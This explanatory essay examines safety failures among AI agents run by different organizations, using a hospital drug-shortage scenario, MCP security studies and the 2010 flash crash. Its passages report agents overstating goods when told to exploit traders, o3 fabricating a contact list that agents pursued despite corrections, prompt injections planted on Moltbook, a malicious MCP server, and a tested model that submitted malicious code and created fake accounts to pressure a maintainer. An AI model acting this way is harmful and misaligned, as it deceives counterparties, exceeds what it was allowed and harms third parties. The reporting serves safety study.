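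This failure has a local remedy, although it seems like a failure of the whole system because each conversation can look reasonable by itself. The seller took part in both conversations and knew how many tablets it had, so software that kept a running total for that one seller would have prevented the second promise.

The effect of the deadlines is harder to deal with locally because the same model became less safe under instructions its counterparties couldn't see. When the researchers told agents to exploit other traders, the share of GPT-5.4's sales in which the item was unavailable or its condition was overstated rose from 14 to 55 percent. GPT-5.5's share rose only from 13 to 16 percent. So a hospital that knows which model a distributor uses still doesn't know how safely the distributor's agent will trade.

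Failures that the buyer and seller didn't correct occurred in other market experiments too. Zhu, Sun and colleagues paired models from several makers in *The automated but risky game* (2025), and some agents exceeded their buyers' budgets or ignored their sellers' costs. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), buyers' agents accepted the first proposal so often that a fast reply had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. In both studies, the researchers controlled all the agents.

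In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings on their behalf for a week in December 2025. NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling* reports that 69 employees took part, each with $100 to spend. The agents had real owners, but those owners were colleagues, and Anthropic had made the models on both sides.

None of these experiments had both different makers and independent owners with something to lose, as the hospital example does with its four organizations. Even a study that assigns different models to different roles may not test how they interact. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) assigned models this way in 576 episodes, but each episode ended when the planning agent successfully handed over the task, so the specialists' models never ran. The paper treats the result as evidence about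 the planner alone.

### Different meanings and shared mistakes

Agents can fail together because they are different or because they are too similar. The order for 18 boxes failed because the two agents read different catalogs, each from its own organization. Using the same language model on both sides would not have helped, since the catalogs would still have differed.

A shared model can also remove a safeguard. Suppose both agents should notice when an order lacks a unit, and each misses 5 percent of such orders. If their mistakes are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of these orders get past both agents, or 25 out of 10,000. If the agents run on the same model and miss the same orders, 500 out of 10,000 get past both.

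Choosing a different maker may not restore that protection. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same maker tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers differed. The models answered separately, so the shared errors did not come from agents influencing one another.

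Interaction can make agents more alike. In the market with Gemini sellers, sellers could read their competitors' tool descriptions and copied the most successful ones. The overlap in wording between descriptions, which Tang and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8. In one round, six of the ten tool descriptions opened with the same sentence.

A group can develop a preference that its members don't have individually. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025) by repeatedly pairing agents and rewarding both when they chose the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on one name. Some names won more often than others even when a single agent showed no preference among them. All the agents in a population used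 the same model and had no separate owners. The convention was harmless, but a tester who examined one agent at a time could not have predicted it.

Variety helps only if the agent with the right answer sticks to it. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that debate between stronger and weaker models could lower accuracy even when the stronger ones were in the majority, because models often gave up correct answers to agree. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, models from three makers debated plant diagnoses from photographs, and the most persuasive models were not the most accurate.

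In the crop study, a model could change its diagnosis only if it cited new visual evidence. This reduced the problem without solving it. A hospital could similarly let its agent change the quantity on an order only if the agent cited a catalog entry.

### The joint evaluation gap

All these experiments required researchers to run every agent, which no organization in the hospital example can do. Hospital A doesn't have the distributor's model, instructions or stock records, and it can't test the live system freely because each test order could tie up real vials. Reid and colleagues say the controls they recommend depend on methods that are still missing, including ways to evaluate multi-agent systems.

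The system would also change after the test. If the hospital, the distributor and the warehouse company each update their software once a month, the combined system can change 36 times a year, and each organization knows of only its own 12 updates in advance.

Even full access would not make exhaustive testing practical. According to *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, a tester might have to run a system of *n* agents for up to *N*ⁿ steps to learn whether it ever calls a dangerous program. *N* depends on the limits placed on each agent. If *N* were only 10, three agents could require 1,000 steps and ten agents could require 10 billion.

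Organizations therefore use simulated counterparties. In *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), for example, ten models completed 2,600 commercial tasks with counterparties that followed fixed rules. The comparison is fair because every model faces the same behavior. But these counterparties can't exploit an agent or misunderstand an order in ways that nobody has programmed.

Using another language model as the counterparty makes the simulation more realistic, but the result depends on which model the tester chooses. In one of the Amazon markets in *Toolflation*, where the sellers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's buying agent was choosing the most capable tool 90 percent of the time by the end, while OpenAI's was choosing it 8 percent of the time. A vendor that tested its tool's description on only one of these buyers could have badly misjudged its sales to the other.

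The *BazaarBench* results also varied with the other agents in the market. Wang and colleagues measured the share of the tested agents' completed purchases in which the seller had misrepresented the item, did not own it or had promised it to someone else. Deadlines raised this share by about 10 percentage points in two of the markets but not in the third, where the other 80 agents ran GPT-5.5.

### Shared test arenas

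Organizations could close part of this gap by connecting their agents to a shared simulated market for testing. Each organization could keep its model and instructions private, because the agents would only need to exchange messages. The market's operator would see every order and could measure quantities that no participant can, such as the total number of vials promised.

*BazaarBench* offers a starting point because Wang and colleagues released its simulator and saved markets. A developer can put a new agent into a population with an existing trading history and compare it with other agents in the same position. A medicines arena could allow the same comparison during a simulated shortage. Its operator could add a second hospital, delay a stock update or change the unit in one catalog, then check whether any patient went without the drug.

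The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has taken up the idea of a common arena in its Scaling Trust programme, which supports research and tools for agents that must coordinate on behalf of people who don't trust one another. An arena with independent entrants would address a weakness of the market experiments, in which one team chose all the agents and wrote all the instructions.

An arena would still test only the agents that organizations choose to submit. A distributor could enter a careful agent and later give it a sales deadline, the kind of change that increased double promises in *BazaarBench*. The operator would therefore need to repeat the tests after updates and include in the scenarios the pressures that owners put on their agents. An arena would be easier to establish than an authority that could order changes, because its operator would not need power over anyone's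 live system. But the operator would have to rely on the participants to act on the results.

### When local guarantees are enough

Local guarantees can be enough when the organization that could cause a harm has the information and the means to prevent it. A seller with one tablet can refuse to promise it twice, and Hospital A can limit its advance payments whatever its suppliers do. The guarantee has to cover harm to outsiders and hold even when the owner sets a deadline, so ordinary software should enforce it where possible.

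Safe parts are not enough when several organizations draw on the same limited supply and nobody tracks the total used, or when two harmless contributions combine to cause harm. Stricter local limits can sometimes prevent these failures, but often only by also refusing safe requests. A small shared mechanism, such as the warehouse company's count of reservations, may be less restrictive.

The experiments don't show what share of real accidents between organizations would fall into each group. The 32 percent of failures that Cemri and colleagues found between agents comes from systems with one designer, and changing a single agent could have prevented some of those failures, for example by having it ask about an unclear instruction. In the drug shortage, no organization alone can guarantee that the last vials go to the patient who needs them most, because that depends on facts held by both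 hospitals.

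## Will organizations adopt constraints nobody can force on them?

The reservation system for the vials works only if several companies choose to use it. Bonds and insurance have the same problem, because a marketplace that requires them may lose sellers to one that doesn't. Views two and four therefore depend on many organizations accepting constraints that nobody can force on them, and supporters of view one expect most to decline.

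Agent protocols are too new to settle this, but the internet's protocols have a record of several decades. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) use that record in *From TCP/IP to MCP* to consider what may happen to MCP and A2A. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, since publicly funded researchers developed the internet's protocols over decades and companies developed the agent protocols in months. But both kinds of protocol become more useful as more people adopt them, which helps them spread and then makes them hard to change.

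### How HTTPS spread

HTTP, the web's basic protocol, had no encryption when its first standard came out in 1996, so anyone on the path between a reader and a website could read or alter the page. Netscape had developed an encryption protocol, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted and renamed in 1999. In 2000 the IETF published the standard for HTTPS, which encrypts HTTP traffic with that protocol.

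For years, websites used HTTPS mainly for payments, where the card industry's rules required it. In February 2017, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) found that half of the most popular sites were still unencrypted by default and that most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the delay to cost and inconvenience. Sites needed certificates, which used to be expensive and were difficult to install, even for knowledgeable people. A site without HTTPS lost very little, because its visitors bore most of the risk.

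By January 2017, Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million free certificates in use. Google's search engine ranked encrypted sites slightly higher, and Chrome and Firefox had begun warning people before they typed a password or card number into an unencrypted page. The White House had also ordered every federal website to use HTTPS by the end of 2016. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of page visits in Chrome rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020.

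Supporters of view one can point to the federal order. 18F (2017), a technology office within the US government, tracked about 1,000 of the executive branch's main web domains. Before the order, 2 percent of them told browsers to refuse unencrypted connections. Eighteen months later, 43 percent did, compared with about 3 percent of the world's million most popular sites. Much of the rise came in December 2016, just before the deadline. 18F concluded that the order had been essential, though it had worked on the change and was partly judging its own success. Federal agencies also answer to the White House, whereas the four organizations in the hospital example have no common authority over them.

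Supporters of view two can reply that most of the web is privately run and adopted HTTPS without any such order. But the browser makers could almost force websites to adopt it, because a few companies decide what almost every visitor to a website sees. An online shop could ignore HTTPS, but a browser warning next to its payment form could drive away customers.

HTTPS adoption has largely leveled off since 2020. Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic and found that for many of them the switch was not especially hard but "simply has not received attention". They announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS. Even a small amount of unencrypted traffic can be dangerous, because an attacker needs only one unencrypted visit.

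### Protocols that depend on other adopters

Other improvements to the internet have spread more slowly. The rates for the last three protocols in this table are the ones that Bucknall and colleagues gave in October 2026:

| Protocol | What it adds | Published | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encryption between browser and website | 2000 | 95 to 99 percent of page visits in Chrome |
| IPv6 | A much larger supply of internet addresses | 1998 | About 50 percent of users |
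| RPKI | A way for networks to check who may direct traffic to a block of addresses | 2012 | About 50 percent coverage |
| DNSSEC | Signatures on the directory that turns domain names into addresses | 2005 | Below 10 percent |

IPv6 mainly changed addresses, not security, so its history is evidence about changing entrenched protocols in general. Computers that use only the old addresses can't communicate directly with those that use only the new ones, so early adopters had to pay to run both.

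HTTPS was an easier case because a website could protect its own visitors without waiting for other websites. DNSSEC offers less to an organization that acts alone, since a company that signs its directory entries gains nothing from computers that don't check signatures, and the people who run those computers gain little from checking until more entries are signed. This is a collective action problem because everyone would benefit if all adopted the protocol, but the first to adopt it get almost nothing for their effort.

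A simple model with invented numbers shows how sensible companies can get stuck. Suppose each of 100 companies can adopt a protocol for $10,000, and each adopter gains $200 from every other adopter. If *n* others have adopted it, adoption pays when:

200 × *n* > 10,000, or *n* > 50

If all 100 companies adopt the protocol, each gains a net 99 × $200 − $10,000 = $9,800. But the first adopter loses $10,000 until others join, so no company has a reason to start. Even a company that joins when 49 others have adopted loses $200.

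The forces that spread HTTPS correspond to different ways out of this trap:

- Free tools lower the cost. If adoption costs $1,000, it pays as soon as six others have adopted.
- Warnings make it expensive to stay out. If a company that doesn't adopt loses $8,000 in sales, it gains by adopting once 11 others have.
- A mandate supplies the early adopters. If a government compels 51 of the companies, the other 49 gain by joining them.

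The mandate in this model reduces the disagreement between views one and two, because an authority over part of a market can change how the rest of it operates. If a public health service told its hospitals to insist on reservation numbers, distributors might find it simplest to provide them to every customer.

The model works less well for constraints that organizations can gain by breaking. Once DNSSEC is in general use, a company has little to gain by dropping it. In a drug shortage, however, Hospital A gains most from ordering outside the reservation system when every other hospital follows it. Someone has to keep checking for violations of such a rule and penalizing them, even after it reaches a critical number of adopters. The history of internet protocols is therefore a better guide to whether organizations will adopt signed agent cards or standard units than to whether they will share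 scarce vials.

Compulsion has sometimes worked and sometimes failed. In 1983, the internet's predecessor, ARPANET, permanently disabled its old protocol and moved every computer to TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. A single switch was possible because ARPANET was a US Department of Defense project with a small community of users. Later in the 1980s, governments, national telephone administrations and large manufacturers backed a rival set of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection. Its committees tried to complete the specifications before anyone had working software, and reconciling competing interests made the results very complicated. By the early 1990s, many of those committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. Official mandates for the rival protocols in the United States and Europe faded, and the protocols largely disappeared.

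### Security flaws in deployed MCP servers

MCP's security rules developed much faster than the web's. The first version, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. The March 2025 version added OAuth, a system for granting limited permissions, and revisions in June and November tightened the rules.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet. About 41 percent of them made their tools available without any authentication. Most of the unauthenticated servers sampled appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 business records with customers' names and contact details.

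They then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and supported dynamic client registration, which lets new clients register themselves so that developers don't have to register every client with every server by hand. Of these, 115 (96.6 percent) had at least one flaw in how they handled registration. Almost all of them accepted registrations from anonymous clients without restricting where the server would later send its authorization codes.

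Zhou and colleagues chose servers that offered this method, so the 96.6 percent does not describe MCP servers in general. They also had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, and those servers may be better protected. Weak security also exists outside MCP. An earlier study they cite found that 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one threat unaddressed.

Since March 2025, MCP has required clients using OAuth to prove, when they collect a token, that they are the same client that asked for permission. Yet Zhou and colleagues also found that 81 of the 119 servers accepted requests without this proof or with a weaker form of it. They suggest that many developers built only what a client and server need to connect. A developer who gets the message format wrong has to fix it because the connection fails. But when a security check is missing, everything seems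 to work until someone exploits the gap, so a protocol's popularity does little to spread its safety rules.

In November 2025, MCP's maintainers responded to the weakness of dynamic registration by making a web address the preferred way for clients to identify themselves. They kept dynamic registration as a fallback so that existing software would still work. Bucknall and colleagues regard this as an early sign that MCP could follow the internet's path. Zhou and colleagues found 2,428 servers with OAuth, of which 1,118 advertised dynamic registration. The maintainers could set a date for removing it, but the longer they wait, the more software the removal will break.

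### The dispute over local servers

MCP servers can also run on the user's computer. The client starts a local server by running a command from its configuration, and MCP's official development kits pass this command to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server. In April 2026, the security company OX Security started a public dispute over this behavior. Its paper *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls it a flaw in the protocol's architecture that every developer who uses the kits inherits.

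OX Security made more than 30 disclosures about individual products, and these led to at least ten public vulnerability records rated high or critical. The company argues that one change to the official kits would have protected all these products. Anthropic declined to make the change and described the behavior as expected.

According to TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft and LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, also said that the design works as intended. They and Anthropic argue that a universal protocol should not restrict what developers can run, and LangChain adds that application developers must check their applications' inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious local server can already run any code once the user has started it. The policy makes whoever deploys a local server with reduced privileges responsible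 for isolating it.

Hirschberg (2026), the chief technology officer of another security company, gives the fullest defense of this position in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*. Many common developer tools, including Git, Docker and Jupyter, also run commands or programs specified in particular files. Some require less approval than MCP clients do. Hirschberg accepts that the products OX Security tested had real bugs, but traces the wider problem to an assumption by the designers of all these tools that a person would review such files, which AI agents can now edit. Changing MCP alone would leave the other tools exposed.

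This defense is weak because it relies on developers, who often do not protect their products. TechTalks estimates that there are tens of thousands of them, and many are not security engineers. SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* notes that GitHub's installation withstood the tests, so developers can provide this protection. But OX Security succeeded against many others. One of them already filtered commands, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post that also promotes its author's security software.

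A central change would also have had drawbacks. OX Security proposed that clients launch only servers with a verified manifest, a file that describes the server and how to start it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this would have broken the way every existing local server starts, and that such a change becomes harder to coordinate as more people use MCP. OX Security also suggested blocking risky programs by default and requiring developers to opt in before using commands with variable parts. These measures would probably have disrupted less software, although filters can fail, as they did in the product that already filtered commands.

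Much of the argument is about who is to blame, whereas a STAMP analyst looks for who has the authority and information to enforce the constraint. The maintainers can change the default for everyone who installs a new version of the kits, but only an application's developer knows whether its configuration could come from a stranger. It would be sensible to make the maintainers responsible for a safe default and the developers responsible for any exceptions. So far, most of the responsibility has stayed with the developers.

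### Who governs MCP and A2A

OX Security took its proposals to Anthropic in January 2026, a month after Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation, which now also hosts A2A, is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit for open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation had 247 member organizations in August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

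Members' influence depends on the fee they pay. Bucknall and colleagues found that the charter allows at most eight members in the top tier, platinum. The eight are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board, which oversees the budget and reviews new projects, and one to the technical committee. The second tier, which includes Visa and Alibaba, shares a single seat on the board. No other members have a seat on either body.

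For the foundation's first three years, a platinum member that has contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, new rules, additional projects and any increase in the cap of eight. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the members with this power. They found neither the cap nor the veto in the two other Linux Foundation funds they examined.

MCP's own leadership is even smaller. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, hold "ultimate authority" over the protocol and its governance. Six core maintainers below them make the final technical decisions. Everyone in both groups works for one of the eight platinum companies. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to MCP's governance, and the community has no procedure for removing them. One lead maintainer also chairs the foundation's technical committee.

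A2A started with a partly different group of companies. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists Cisco, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow among the founding organizations when Google donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation. None of these four is a platinum member. AAIF argues that A2A's partner organizations, some of them direct competitors, will cooperate only if no single participant controls the protocol. The charter prevents control by one company, but it leaves most of the power with eight companies.

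The IETF has no formal membership, anyone can join a working group, and groups decide by rough consensus instead of voting. A committee of ten, drawn at random each year from volunteers who take part regularly, appoints many of its senior leaders. Twenty eligible participants can petition to remove a leader, and another randomly chosen committee then decides. In practice the IETF is less open than these rules suggest. Companies pay employees to contribute full time, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 percent of its drafts from 2010 to 2019.

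Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could favor their employers' products or refuse security measures their employers dislike. They do not claim this has happened, and they acknowledge that a small group may be able to improve security faster. The IETF's history supports their caution about concentrated power less clearly when it comes to adoption, because its open procedures did not get organizations to quickly adopt IPv6, DNSSEC or RPKI, which it also published. An open process may produce a fairer rule, but each company still decides whether to implement it.

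### Whether the maintainers are designers

The maintainers of MCP and A2A decide what the messages between agents can contain, so they arguably act as a common designer of the connections between agents, if not of the agents themselves. They can make a field mandatory or remove a feature, as MCP's maintainers did when they removed sessions in July 2026. Their development kits also set defaults in software whose developers may never read the specification. When MCP's maintainers require a server to reject tokens meant for another server, they assign a safety constraint to a component, much as an aircraft designer would. By the same argument, leaving a constraint out of the protocol is also a design decision.

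But a designer in STAMP's sense also ensures that the controllers have enough authority and feedback to enforce the constraints. The maintainers can't see which agents are running, which version they use or what they have promised one another. They learn about security problems mainly from people who report them. According to Model Context Protocol, a security interest group helps people who file private reports reach the right maintainer. The project's security policy covers flaws in the specification and the official kits. The order for 18 boxes involved no such flaw, so the policy would not have covered it even if the hospital had discovered the mistake.

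The maintainers design the interface between agents, but they don't control the system that forms around it and can't make anyone follow a new rule. The FDA can remove a dangerous drug from the American market, but MCP's maintainers could not order anyone to add a security check to the 81 servers that skipped it. Bucknall and colleagues describe influence over a specification as soft power, because developers are free to deviate from the specification.

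Four of the companies behind the protocols, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also make widely used applications that connect to MCP servers. This gives them power somewhat like that of the browser makers. They could warn users about servers that fail a security check, or refuse to connect to them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar warnings in the official development kits, free automated scanning of servers, and requirements from governments and large customers. Such measures could spread safe registration and signed tool descriptions without a general law. They would not reach a distributor that writes its own client software, and they would give more power to companies that already govern the protocols.

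The warehouse company that stores the vials can set rules as the browser makers did, because distributors have to accept its conditions for releasing them. But it earns its storage fee even if two hospitals have been promised the same vial, so it has little financial reason to require reservations. One of its customers may have to make them a condition of the storage contract.

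## Who can detect and stop a failure that crosses organizations?

Suppose the warehouse company never requires reservations, and the distributor's agent again promises 60 vials to each hospital from a stock of 100. The outcome depends on how soon someone notices and whether that person can act. Each of the four organizations holds only part of the evidence and controls only its own software. If one company owned all the agents, its engineers could read every log and switch off any agent.

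### What each organization's log shows

Hospital A's order goes through on Monday at 9:00 and Hospital B's at 9:10. On Tuesday, the distributor's driver collects 60 vials for Hospital A. On Wednesday, the driver comes back for Hospital B's 60 and finds only 40. By then, the logs contain the following:

| Organization | What its log shows | What is missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | An order for 60 vials, completed and delivered | Hospital B's order |
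| Hospital B | An order for 60 vials, marked "completed" | Hospital A's order and the stock level |
| Distributor | Both orders, and a stock level of 100 before each | How urgently each hospital needs the drug |
| Warehouse company | Two stock checks, then a request for 60 vials that it could not fill | Which hospitals the vials were for |

The distributor could have found the mistake on Monday at 9:10 by adding two numbers in its own log. If nobody programmed its agent to do that, the first sign of trouble is Wednesday's failed collection. The warehouse company notices the failure but can tell only the distributor, which may prefer to look for more stock before admitting that it broke a promise. By then, Hospital B has lost two days in which it could have tried other suppliers. Hospital A may have vials to spare, but neither hospital knows that the other is a customer.

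An investigator would want to connect each promise with the stock check behind it, but Hospital A's log identifies the order by its A2A task number, while the warehouse company's log records only a tool call from the distributor. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. They propose combining verifiable identities with a shared log that reveals any tampering, in which each organization signs the record of its own agents' actions. Signing commits an organization to one account of an action, though it doesn't prove that the action took place.

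The records also need a common reference. Engineers often give a request a number and pass it along with every further call that the request causes. The web standard W3C Trace Context defines a format for this. With such numbers, the warehouse company's log would show that two orders had relied on the same 100 vials. But if one organization in the chain drops the number, later calls can't be traced back to the original request this way.

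Even with a complete record, investigators may not be able to identify a culprit. Suppose 20 hospitals hear rumors of a shortage and each orders five extra vials. Each order is reasonable, but together they use up the whole stock. Reid and colleagues point out that when harm arises from many reasonable actions, investigators can attribute it only to the group. Someone has to monitor the hospitals' combined orders to notice the problem in time.

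Monitoring a whole platform can reveal patterns that are hard to see from a single agent. In a risk assessment cited by Reid and colleagues, Riegler and Gautam found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents reading Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. One actor had posted the same text 60 times, but the owner of a single agent might have noticed one strange post and thought little of it.

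At this stage, the four views lead to different responses. An authority over the whole system could make the organizations pool their records and suspend the distributor. Shared protocols can make the records match, but someone still has to read the records. An organization that relies on its own guarantees can stop its own agent and use its reserve stock, though it may never learn what went wrong elsewhere. Courts, insurers and card networks can make the distributor pay, but usually too late to help the patient.

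### How an owner withdraws an agent's authority

Noticing a failure and telling the agents about it may not be enough to stop it. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on different companies' models share a digital workspace. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude agent created an empty file named after the list. The agents took the file as proof of the list and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them the list did not exist. A person eventually stopped the search. The experiment had a single operator, which later banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information.

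Between organizations, an owner has to withdraw an agent's authority in several places. If Hospital A discovers that someone has tampered with its ordering agent, revocation might go as follows:

1. An administrator removes the agent's permissions in the hospital's identity system. No other organization knows about the change yet.
2. The hospital tells each authorization server that issues tokens to the agent to stop doing so. Tokens already issued may still work.
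3. A tool server that receives an old token either asks the issuer whether it is still valid or checks only its signature and expiry time. Asking stops the agent at once but adds a query to every call. With the other method, the token works until it expires.
4. The hospital shuts down any helpers the agent has created. Reid and colleagues warn that helpers can keep running after their supervisor stops, and recommend passing the shutdown signal down to them and giving each a time limit.
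5. The hospital asks its counterparties to cancel open orders. Revocation affects only future actions, so any promises the agent has already made still stand.

The delay in the third step matters because agents act quickly. If tokens last an hour and the agent places one order a minute, it could place up to 60 more orders after the hospital removes its permissions. With five-minute tokens, it could place at most five. But the agent would then have to renew its token 12 times an hour, and if the authorization server went down, every agent that relied on it would stop within five minutes.

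### The purchase above the new limit

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a spending limit was cut from $20,000 to $10,000, but the buyer completed only the first of these steps. Its agent was negotiating for server hardware in an online marketplace and had checked the limit only at the start. Maintenance problems stretched the negotiation over several days.

Suppose the agent agreed to pay $15,000. The seller acted in good faith and may already have shipped the hardware, so the buyer can't simply cancel. Its practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Several repairs could have prevented this outcome:

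| Repair | Who has to adopt it | How it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent checks its limit again just before committing | The buyer | The agent finds the $10,000 limit and stops | The company notices its mistake only after the deal |
| The agent's credential expires every day | The buyer and whoever checks the credential | The next day's credential carries the lower limit | The agent closes the deal before the old credential expires |
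| Both agents restate the terms and wait for approval | The buyer and the seller | An employee sees the price before the deal is final | The employee approves it out of habit |
| The marketplace allows a cooling-off period | The marketplace and its members | The company can cancel after the deal | Nobody reviews the purchase in time |

Checking the limit again is the easiest fix, so it should come first. Employee approval suits large purchases, but Reid and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire reviewers until they approve automatically. They suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many of them the reviewers catch.

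The cooling-off period is the only one of these repairs that helps after the agent has committed, but it can harm others. With a 24-hour period, Hospital A could tie up 60 vials for a day and then cancel, while a patient at Hospital B waited. Buyers could also order from three sellers and cancel two of the orders. For scarce medicines, a much shorter period or a cancellation fee would be safer.

### The flash crash of 2010

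Financial markets have stopped fast failures among programs with different owners before. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. The crash briefly wiped out about $1 trillion in value. Staff of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash.

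*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the main finding of the regulators' report. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was set to keep its sales at 9 percent of recent trading volume.

Other firms' programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, for example, a program that targets 9 percent of volume raises its sales from 900 to 1,800, even if the extra trades are just the same contracts being resold. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

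At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. CME Group, which owns the exchange, reported that the price then rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 within three minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program was still selling until 2:51. The exchange stopped the fall without identifying the program or switching it off, because the pause gave buyers time to return.

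The pause covered one product on one exchange. Trading in individual shares continued elsewhere, and some shares sold for a penny. Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the regulators' staff acknowledging that the circuit breakers that could halt the whole stock market did not trigger. Those breakers then required a fall of at least 10 percent in the Dow Jones index.

The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011) concluded that the five-second pause had worked, but doubted that five seconds would always be enough. During the crash, many trading programs had shut down automatically until senior staff could review and restart them. If that happened in the futures market, a pause might end before any buyers came back. The committee recommended that regulators and exchanges consider a second, longer safeguard for such cases.

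In June 2010, regulators and exchanges also began testing a rule for large companies' shares. If a share's price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, every market paused trading in that share for at least five minutes. The committee noted that a single mistaken trade could trigger the pause, and it favored adding price bands that would let trading continue within limits. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes the bands that followed, along with market-wide halts after falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent. The SEC also stopped brokers from giving customers unfiltered access to exchanges and required them to apply risk controls designed to catch mistaken orders and enforce preset credit limits.

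The investigation was slow. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 12 days after the crash and the full findings to almost five months after it. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, a single record that follows each order from start to finish across all markets. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020, even though the regulator could compel everyone to take part.

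### What could replace an exchange

Markets had exchanges that could pause trading, and regulators that could demand records and change the rules. Agents on open networks have no equivalent of either, but some organizations could do part of an exchange's job. The warehouse company comes closest for the vials because it can stop releasing them. A marketplace operator can freeze orders on its own platform, and a card network can block payments. A company that hosts a language model can cut off agents that use it, but not agents that run an open-weight model on their owners' hardware.

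A pause also has to suit the process it interrupts. Five seconds can be enough for trading programs, but hospital staff would need longer to read the orders and call one another. A long halt could deprive a patient of the drug, so the warehouse company could block new orders from agents while allowing a pharmacist to release vials in an emergency.

The designers would have to decide whether to publish the level that triggers a halt. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding it from participants so that their agents can't exploit it. Stock exchanges publish theirs, and the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee argued that the absence of clear stopping points had added to traders' uncertainty in 2010. Some traders responded by withdrawing and others by selling. If the trigger were hidden, hospitals might similarly order early because they feared a halt was coming. For scarce medicines, it would be better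 to publish the trigger and limit each hospital's orders as stock approaches it.

### The altered Postmark tool server

In September 2025, security researchers found what ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) describes as the first malicious MCP server in real use. The tool server, postmark-mcp, let agents send emails through Postmark, an email delivery company. Postmark said it had no involvement in the package. Its developer had published it on npm, a public registry of software packages, and built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside server.

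The emails still arrived, and recipients can't see hidden copies, so users had little reason to suspect anything. Koi Security discovered the change, a single added line of code. By then, users were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*.

The developer or npm could withdraw the package, but that would not remove copies already installed, so each affected organization had to complete the shutdown itself. Snyk's advisory of 26 September, *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), told users to uninstall the package, replace any passwords or keys they had sent through it, and search their email logs for the outside address. Postmark, whose name the package used, could only warn people.

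On the same day, the OSV database of software vulnerabilities published a record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), that names the package and the first harmful version in a format that companies' software can check automatically. No comparable format exists for warning other hospitals that a distributor's agent counts in vials when the hospitals order in boxes.

### The July 2026 test

An outsider may have even less power over an agent that someone else runs. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted.

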